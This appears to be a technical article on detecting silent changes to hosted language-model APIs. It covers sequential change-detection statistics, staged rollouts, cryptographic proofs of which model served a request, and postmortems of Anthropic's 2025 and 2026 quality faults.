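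In trials on models that Leshin and colleagues hosted themselves, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, but testing each check separately might have missed that change altogether. In November 2025, the monitor was run on live endpoints serving a Kimi K2 model. It raised an alarm at nearly every check of DeepInfra's version and at none of the checks of the version served by Moonshot, the model's developer. An endpoint as variable as DeepInfra's needs a wider baseline for alarms to be informative.

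Repeated comparisons with the same baseline are not independent. If the baseline happens to be unusual, every later set of responses will look different from it, and multiplying the payoffs could count the same chance difference many times. The tester can reduce this risk by comparing the baseline with responses from several more days before monitoring starts and using the results to define normal variation.

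### A cheap test that triggers graded probes

Chauvin and colleagues recommend tracking log-probabilities first and running more thorough tests whenever the tracking raises an alarm. They didn't test this arrangement, but its likely cost is easy to estimate for the running example.

In the first stage, the tester sends "x" every hour, which costs 14 cents a year. If the model changes, an alarm could come within about a day. After an alarm, the tester sends 750 graded probes and compares their error rate with that of 750 responses from before the change. As calculated earlier, this comparison detects a rise from 10% to 15% about 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With algebra questions, the new probes cost about 28 cents. The tester could have a result within two days, compared with 13 days for CUSUM at one graded probe an hour.

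The two-stage design reduces the work more if people have to grade the answers. A company that checks 20 answers a day needs 7,300 labels a year. With two alarms a year, the two-stage design needs 750 labels for the original baseline and 750 for each alarm, or 2,250 in total. After each alarm, the new responses become the next baseline.

The tester must collect the first 750 responses in advance but doesn't need to grade them until an alarm occurs. The same people or judge can then grade old and new responses together, in random order and without knowing which are which. This prevents a change in the judge from looking like a change in the model.

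The second stage filters out most of the alarms caused by harmless changes. If there are ten such alarms a year and each graded comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse about once every two years. But the graded probes can't help if the first stage misses a change. To cover that case, the tester can also run a slow, continuous stream of graded probes and pass the results to CUSUM or ADWIN.

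## When the provider chooses the timing and size of updates

The delays calculated so far mostly assume that a model changes once, for every request, and stays changed. Real updates often break these assumptions. A provider may try a new version on a small share of requests, extend it in steps, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The provider also chooses the date of the update, perhaps after seeing the same answers as the tester.

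### Random dates and worst dates

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev treated the date of a change as random, with odds that the tester knows. The usual assumption is that the change has the same small probability *ρ* of happening at each probe. With one probe an hour and 0.86 changes a year, the rate found on live endpoints, *ρ* is about one in 10,000. The detector tracks *π*, the probability that the change has already happened. At each probe, *π* first rises slightly, because the change could have happened just then:

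*π̃* = *π* + (1 − *π*)*ρ*.

Bayes' rule then adjusts it for the answer:

new *π* = *π̃L* / (*π̃L* + 1 − *π̃*).

Here *L* is the multiplier from the betting example, 1.5 for a wrong answer and 0.944 for a right one. The detector raises an alarm when *π* reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) states that this rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. This holds only if *ρ* is correct. If the provider actually changes the model only once in ten years, an alarm at 90% is correct only about half the time.

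Gary Lorden's criterion (1971) makes no assumption about when the change occurs. It measures a detector by its average delay under the worst possible change date and the worst possible run of earlier answers. Lorden proved that CUSUM is approximately optimal by this criterion when false alarms are rare, and fifteen years later George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion that still takes the worst date but averages over the earlier answers.

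Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, explains when each criterion is suitable. Shiryaev's and Pollak's assume that the date of a change doesn't depend on the model's earlier answers, while Lorden's allows it to. Even a provider that isn't hostile might create this dependence by releasing an update because complaints have risen, or by waiting until the service has been stable for a while. Moustakides argues that the other two criteria can't replace Lorden's when the date may depend on the data, although some statisticians call Lorden's too pessimistic. Simulations that fix the date in advance don't test cases where it depends on earlier answers.

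CUSUM takes longest, on average, to detect a change that happens when its score is zero, which is also its starting score. The 310 probes calculated earlier for the running example are the average delay from a score of zero, so the provider can't make the average delay longer by choosing another date.

The provider's choices also don't affect the average run length, which concerns streams in which nothing changes. They can invalidate the earlier estimates of how many alarms would be real, because those depend on how often detectable changes happen. DDM's worst-case detection delay has no limit, since the delay keeps growing with the length of the stable history. ADWIN's theorem assumes independent labels, so its proof doesn't cover an update that the provider times in response to earlier answers.

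A tester who doesn't know the size of the change can run several CUSUMs at once, each set to detect a different new error rate, such as 11%, 12.5%, 15% and 25%. Each needs a higher threshold than a single CUSUM would, to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

### Updates that reach only some requests

Suppose a provider sends a random 16% of requests to a new version, the same share that were affected at the peak of a 2025 fault at Anthropic. If the old version errs on 10% of probes and the new one on 15%, the tester measures an error rate of 10.8%. The information per probe is 0.00035, down from 0.0122 when every request goes to the new version. The simple formula for CUSUM's delay then gives about 26,500 probes instead of 750.

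That can't be the delay of a monitor that averages one false alarm every 10,000 probes, because a rise in errors only brings the alarm forward. The simple formula uses a threshold that is much too high for such a small change. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give exact formulas for a continuous version of CUSUM. With threshold *h* and information *I* per observation, they are

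average run length = (*e*^*h* − *h* − 1) / *I*,

delay = (*e*^(−*h*) + *h* − 1) / *I*.

For a run length of 10,000, *h* is about 1.8 and the delay is about 2,850 probes, or 119 days at one probe an hour. The table applies the same method to other shares, with each CUSUM set for the error rate in its row. A CUSUM still set for a 15% error rate would need about 3,700 probes to detect the 16% rollout.

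| Share of requests that get the new version | Error rate the tester measures | Delay, in probes | Extra wrong answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 310 | 15 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 800 | 20 |
| 16% | 10.8% | 2,850 | 23 |
| 5% | 10.25% | 6,100 | 15 |

The last column is the delay multiplied by the rise in the error rate. It is highest for a change of medium size, because larger changes cause an alarm sooner and smaller ones do less harm per probe. Ramtin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an adversary who knows the average run length. The damage is greatest when the size of the change is inversely proportional to the square root of the run length, and this maximum damage grows in proportion to the same square root. Making false alarms four times rarer therefore doubles the damage the worst change can do before the alarm.

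A rollout normally doesn't stay at 16%. If it reaches every request after two weeks, the first stage adds very little evidence and the alarm comes about 310 probes after the full release, so the staging delays the alarm by about two weeks. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) adapts CUSUM to changes that arrive in stages. The detector keeps a score for each stage and carries evidence over from one stage to the next. The tester has to specify the error rate in each stage but not how long the stage lasts. The detector would help little with a two-week stage but more with one that lasted for months.

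Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that mixed traffic also weakens direct comparisons of outputs. For example, on one of B3IT's tied prompts, a full update can move a token's share of the answers from 50% to 100%. If 16% of requests get the new version, the share rises to only 58%.

### Certain customers and certain hours

A provider may assign whole accounts to the new version instead of individual requests. If it moves 16% of accounts, a tester with only one account has an 84% chance of seeing no change. With ten unrelated accounts, the chance that at least one gets the new version is 83%.

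The tester should monitor each account separately, because pooling the answers would shrink the rise again. With one probe an hour on each of the ten accounts, each CUSUM must average 100,000 probes between false alarms for the ten together to average one every 10,000 hours. The CUSUM on an affected account then raises an alarm after about 490 probes, or 20 days. With the algebra questions priced earlier, probing all ten accounts would cost about $33 a year.

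Changes that apply only at certain hours raise a similar problem. If a provider uses a lighter model during the four busiest hours of the day, one in six hourly probes reaches that model. A CUSUM on the whole stream would take nearly four months to detect the change, almost as long as for the 16% rollout. If the tester splits the day into six four-hour blocks and monitors each separately, the monitor for the busy block raises an alarm after 310 of its own probes, or 78 days. Splitting the stream doesn't add false alarms, because each probe goes to only one monitor. Sending all 24 daily probes during the busy hours would cut the delay to 13 days but leave the rest of the day unmonitored.

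### Many small updates

Suppose a provider makes ten monthly updates, each of which raises the error rate by half a percentage point, so that it goes from 10% to 15%. A tester who compares each month's 720 probes with the previous month's, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, has an 8% or 9% chance of detecting a given update. If the tester instead compares the month after the last update with the month before the first, the chance of detecting the total increase is 89%.

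Any monitor that keeps replacing its baseline has this weakness, including Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor and the rule Chauvin and colleagues used in their live survey. ADWIN is better at catching a steady rise, but only until an alarm makes it discard old data.

The remedy is a permanent baseline. The tester saves the questions, responses and error rate from the day the customer or regulator approved the model, and never lets software replace them automatically. Xie mentions work on systems of several AI agents in which fixed baselines may be inadequate because the agents learn or drift. A fixed baseline would also keep causing alarms after an update the customer has accepted, so the tester should replace it when the customer formally accepts a new version, and only then. The tester can also keep a moving baseline to date each change, and use the permanent one to measure the total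 change.

A detector that has just reset is also less sensitive, because it has few answers from the new version. In the running example, ADWIN needs about 1,200 stable probes, which take 50 days at one an hour. A second update may well come in that time, since a provider that has released a faulty version will want to fix it quickly. The new baseline would then mix answers from two versions. To guard against this, the tester can leave the old detector running until the new baseline is complete, and check that the first and second halves of the new baseline agree.

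### Changes that end before the alarm

Average delay is a poor measure for a change that the provider soon reverses, because the alarm may come after the model is back to normal. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends the probability of an alarm within a fixed period instead.

If the error rate in the running example rises to 15% for a week, CUSUM with hourly probes has about a 23% chance of raising an alarm before the week ends. For a two-week change, the chance is about 69%. Sending four probes an hour raises the one-week chance to about 88%, even with a higher threshold that keeps the number of false alarms per year the same. Hourly probes would almost certainly miss a change that lasts only a day, unless it was much larger than five percentage points.

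Temporary changes may also recur. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) adapts Pollak's and Lorden's criteria to this case by adding up the chances of a timely alarm in each episode. With hourly probes, the tester would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting at least one of four separate one-week changes. A tester who needs to detect every episode has to send more probes.

### Recognised probes and API limits

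These calculations assume that the endpoint handles probes like any other requests. A provider might recognise some probes and treat them differently, and the monitor would then measure a service that ordinary customers don't get. No statistical correction can solve this, because the error stream covers only the tester's own requests.

API limits can also interfere with monitoring. On 24 September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. Their test needed only one. OpenAI's own API still allowed such short answers, and nothing suggests that the rule was aimed at monitors. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, the minimum would raise the cost of hourly log-probability tracking from $0.14 to only about $1.70 a year.

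Other limits are harder to work around. B3IT couldn't monitor two OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon's Bedrock service because the service hid the models' reasoning, which included the first token of output. Chauvin and colleagues also hit OpenRouter's rate limits when traffic was heavy and had to resend the requests later. A tester who dropped rejected probes would have too few answers from busy periods, when a provider may be most likely to switch to a lighter model.

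Providers can have good reasons to limit what their APIs reveal. Cai and colleagues describe how researchers used a feature for adjusting token probabilities to reconstruct a model's full set of probabilities. Several large providers then removed or restricted the feature, which protected their models from copying but left auditors with less information.

### Would a provider hide a change?

Most providers probably do not want to deceive their customers. Many publish change logs, and staged releases and quick reversals are sensible ways to limit the damage from a bad update. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) add that treating monitoring requests differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

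However, cutting corners can also save a provider money, as Guo, Qu and colleagues note in *IMMACULATE* (2026), and the threat to its reputation deters it only if somebody is likely to notice. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from copies with coarsely rounded weights, using 10,000 training texts per version. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so customers reading the answers would probably not notice either.

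Most customers can reasonably assume that the provider is honest but releases updates in stages, at awkward times and sometimes only briefly. They can deal with these practices cheaply by monitoring each account and hour separately and keeping a permanent baseline. Protection against deliberate concealment costs more and is mainly worthwhile for regulators and for customers who would suffer serious harm from a hidden change.

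### Defences and their costs

Randomizing probe times takes almost no extra effort. The tester can choose a random minute in each hour so that probes don't always coincide with the same scheduled task or miss the same short change.

Fresh questions that resemble normal use are harder for the provider to recognise as probes, but they need new answer keys. Changing the questions can also look like a change in the model. Suppose a model always gets the same 10% of a large collection of questions wrong. Two random sets of 100 questions from that collection could easily differ by four points in their error rates, even though the model is the same. It's safer to draw every probe from the whole collection and use each question only once. At one probe an hour, that takes 8,760 questions with known answers each year.

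Separate accounts help only if the provider can't easily link them, so they should belong to different organisations or at least different teams. Each account needs its own probes, billing and administration.

Several organisations can also pool their results. If ten of them each send one probe an hour and raise the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare per year, CUSUM detects the full five-point change in about two days instead of 13, and the 16% rollout in about 32 days instead of 119. The organisations have to use the same questions and labels, or calibrate each stream separately. They also have to keep the questions private, since a published set is easier to recognise.

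The cost of a shared monitor depends heavily on the test it runs. DailyBench, a public project, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and closed after 40 days. Hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year at the prices of the inexpensive endpoints in its field trial.

The most direct defence is for the provider to prove which model it ran. *IMMACULATE* describes a way to do this without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. While answering requests, its server commits to the scores from which it chose each token. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and asks for proofs only after the answers arrive. Each proof gives the distance between the server's scores and those of the committed model at full precision.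 A different model produces larger distances than ordinary rounding does.

The provider doesn't have to prove every answer. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider would cheat on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would save little. In their example, the check catches only 1% of the dishonest answers and never flags an honest one. To have a 95% chance of catching the provider, the auditor needs about

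ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

requests. If 16% of requests went to another model, about 1,900 would be enough, even if that model had the same error rate. Guo and colleagues' prototype slowed the server by only about 1%.

The alternatives need more computation or give weaker guarantees. Trusted hardware, which runs the model in a protected part of the chip and certifies the software, adds about 20% overhead on Nvidia's H100 and works only on certain chips. zkLLM, an older cryptographic system, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. TOPLOC, a lighter method, is much faster but, like all the others, needs the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) similarly criticizes many existing methods for requiring access that hosted services don't offer.

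A single customer can rarely demand that cooperation, but a regulator or a very large buyer might make it a condition of approval or purchase. They would still need graded probes when the provider commits to a new model, because the proof doesn't show whether the new model's answers are better or worse.

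## From an alarm to its cause

Most customers can't demand proof of which model answered them, so after an alarm they have to work out the cause without access to the provider's systems. The provider may have changed the model, but the customer's own software, the users' questions or the judge may have changed instead, or the alarm may be due to chance.

Four checks help separate these explanations. The control in the table is a model that the tester runs on their own computers and calls directly. The same judge labels every answer.

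| What changed | Stored probes sent straight to the API | Stored probes sent through the customer's software | Old answers judged again | Control model on current questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's service | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| The customer's software | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| The users' questions | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| The judge | Different | Different | Different | Different |
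| Nothing (chance) | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### Repeating the probes and dating the change

The tester should first resend the stored probes and count only the new answers. The answers that triggered the alarm can't confirm it, because a detector raises an alarm when errors have been frequent, which can happen by chance. In the running example, the answers that push CUSUM's score from zero to its threshold have an error rate of about 15% even in a false alarm, when the model's true error rate is still 10%.

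If the baseline is well known, 360 new probes are usually enough to tell whether the error rate has risen to 15% and to estimate the new rate to within about four percentage points. If the new answers look normal, the alarm may have been false, or a temporary fault may have ended. A tester who has saved every response with its request time can examine the period around the alarm.

CUSUM also estimates the time of the change as the last time its score was zero or below. This estimate is rough. With plenty of data before and after a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, a standard approximation gives a 90% margin of about 340 probes either way, or two weeks at one probe an hour. For a rise from 10% to 30%, the margin is only about 30 probes.

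A four-week window makes it hard to match an alarm to a specific entry in a provider's changelog, since a busy changelog will nearly always have an entry in that period. Comparing outputs hourly, for example by tracking log-probabilities, can often narrow the date of the change to a day.

### Comparing with a control model

The tester must keep a control model's weights unchanged, along with the software, settings and hardware that run it. The model's error rate on stored probes with an answer key should then stay the same. If the rate changes, the fault is probably in the tester's own code.

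The control is most useful on live traffic, where the questions can change. Suppose a company sends 1,000 of its users' questions to both models before an alarm and another 1,000 after it, and the same judge grades all the answers.

| | Error rate before | Error rate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 10% | 18% | +8 |
| Control model | 20% | 23% | +3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +5 |

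This calculation is called difference-in-differences. The control can't have changed, so harder questions or a stricter judge must have caused its three extra points. If they also added three points to the endpoint's error rate, the other five came from the provider's service.

If all four error rates were independent, the five-point estimate would have a standard error of 2.4 points and would be barely distinguishable from zero. But both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, so some of the chance variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

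The weak point is the assumption that harder questions would have raised both models' error rates by the same number of points. They might instead multiply both models' odds of an error by the same factor. The control's odds rose by a factor of about 1.2, which would raise the endpoint's error rate from 10% to only 11.7% and leave 6.3 points of its increase unexplained. The choice between these assumptions matters less when the control and the endpoint have nearly the same error rate. A judge may also treat the two models' mistakes differently, so it is still worth having people label a sample.

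### Other endpoints, notices and identifiers

Many models are available from more than one company. Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on 131 endpoints that served only 78 different models. If one provider's version of a model changes and the others don't, the cause is probably at that provider. If they all change on the same day, the tester should check their own judge and software before suspecting several companies.

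The next things to check are changelogs and status pages. A status notice can confirm a problem without explaining it. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services. The first notice gave no cause, and "degraded performance" could have meant worse answers or slower ones.

Some APIs return an identifier with each response, which is how one Gemini user noticed the redirected preview. OpenAI has offered a system_fingerprint field meant to identify the configuration of the servers behind a response. A new value gives the tester an exact date to investigate, but an unchanged value is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the provider decides which changes the identifier covers.

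### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three server faults that worsened several Claude models' answers. Users complained for weeks before the company found the causes.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased the number of misrouted requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server as the first message, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

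The postmortem doesn't include an error rate for the misrouted answers. If misrouting raised their error rate from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate at first was 10.08%, and an outside monitor would have needed more than a million probes to detect the rise. At one probe an hour, about five probes would have reached the wrong servers by 29 August. From then until Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, the monitor would have recorded at most two or three extra errors, even if the share of misrouted requests had stayed at its peak.

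An identifier for the group of servers would have let the tester look at the misrouted answers separately. At the peak, about 630 probes would then have been enough, compared with about 3,200 to detect the rise in the overall error rate.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally caused models to give high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which put Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in some code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

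A monitor that counted only wrong answers to multiple-choice questions would probably have missed this, because stray characters are unlikely to appear in a reply of a few tokens. A separate stream for unexpected characters would have been much more sensitive. If such characters appeared in one long answer in 100, hourly probes of Sonnet 4 would have had an 85% chance of catching at least one in those eight days. Even one is suspicious when they normally appear in one answer in 10,000.

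The third fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

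Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. An outside tester who repeated a failed probe only once might have got a correct answer and dismissed the alarm. Repeating the whole set of probes several times, at busy and quiet hours, would have been safer. At temperature 0, a missing top token would also have produced first tokens that had never appeared before, which a direct comparison with earlier responses could detect.

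For about a week, all three faults may have affected Sonnet 4 at once. Each produced different symptoms, at different rates and on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Comparing platforms would have helped narrow down the causes, because the corrupted output and the compiler fault didn't affect Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and misrouting on Bedrock peaked at 0.18% of requests. But with the error rates assumed above, a tester would have needed about 6,500 probes on both Anthropic's API and Bedrock to detect the difference at the peak, which lasted only an hour.

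Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers check some outputs by hand, and released new versions to a small group first. The company says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A monitor that labels only the final answer can miss such mistakes for the same reason. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change.

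Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Mike Hearn, writing on Hacker News, criticized an apparent lack of unit tests and said the published test for the compiler bug merely printed its outputs. Unit tests would suit a fault like that one better than a larger benchmark, because they can check directly whether the most probable token is missing.

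### Faults outside the model in 2026

Users complained again in spring 2026, but this time the API was working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes in the software around the model, mainly Claude Code.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Probes that could have detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort reduced from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Difficult tasks at the default setting |
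| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after a long pause | 26 March to 10 April | Long tasks with a break of over an hour |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Many coding tasks with the tool's own system prompt |

Probes sent straight to the API would have missed all three. Anthropic explained the change in reasoning effort in a message inside Claude Code, though most users kept the new default. The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug. Anthropic had meant to clear the reasoning once, to make resuming an old session cheaper, but the tool kept clearing it, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

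The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal tests. In a broader set of evaluations run later, performance fell by 3% on one. If that drop corresponds to a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13%, a monitor with a known baseline would need about 950 probes to detect it. At one probe an hour, it would have sent fewer than 100 before Anthropic removed the instruction.

Records of ordinary use can reveal changes that short probes miss. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms it describes closely match those Laurenzo found. A tester could record whether each session began with research or an edit and pass the results to ADWIN,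 without grading the code.

A customer's own software can also change silently. LiteLLM makes a gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to different AI providers. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how two versions of the gateway broke prompt caching for Claude Code sessions on Bedrock between 4 and 10 July. Caching lets a provider reuse work on text it has already processed. According to LiteLLM, a fix for rejected requests had moved some instructions to the start of the prompt, which invalidated the stored text after them. Costs rose but correctness didn't suffer, so an error-rate monitor would have missed the fault. Monitoring costs or cached tokens per request would have revealed it.

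### Choosing a response

If a provider has pointed an alias to a new model, the customer can request the old snapshot by name while the provider still offers it. Pinning a snapshot doesn't protect against server faults, so it wouldn't have solved the problems of August 2025. Moving to the same model on Bedrock would have avoided almost all of them.

Switching to a different model makes sense only if the customer has already tested it on the same tasks. If the alternative errs on 12% of probes, it's worth using when the current model's error rate rises to 15%, but not when it rises to 11%. The customer may also need to change their prompts before the alternative works as well as it did in tests.

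Chishti and colleagues propose compatibility tests for updates that the customer can postpone. The customer writes down what the application needs, then tests each kind of risk separately and postpones the update if any result misses its target. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, get the format right every time and produce no security violations.

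The paper acknowledges that its thresholds are intuitive and not statistically calibrated. With 100 database tests, a model that passes 96% on average would miss the target of more than 95% about 37% of the time, even if it hadn't changed. With 1,000 tests, this falls to about 7%. Even after zero violations in 100 security tests, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%.

After a silent change, compatibility tests can help the customer decide whether to move to another model. They can't block the change itself, because it is already in use when the customer finds out.

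### What providers have to disclose

Providers' promises of notice mostly cover model retirements. Anthropic has promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. In its 2025 postmortem, it also said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That is a promise about its intentions, and doesn't guarantee that customers will hear about an accidental fault while it is happening.

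In 2025 customers heard about the routing fault five weeks after it began. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that it had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September. The notice also described the compiler fault but not the corrupted output. Customers learned of the 16% peak from the postmortem on 17 September. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts and broader tests of changes to Claude Code's system prompt. It also created an account on X to explain product decisions.

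The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that build AI systems on them, and to keep it up to date. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents, but to the authorities rather than to customers.

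The annex doesn't mention error rates or advance notice of changes in behaviour. Documentation for Sonnet 4 that met the annex's requirements could have stayed accurate throughout August 2025, even while one request in six was going to the wrong servers.
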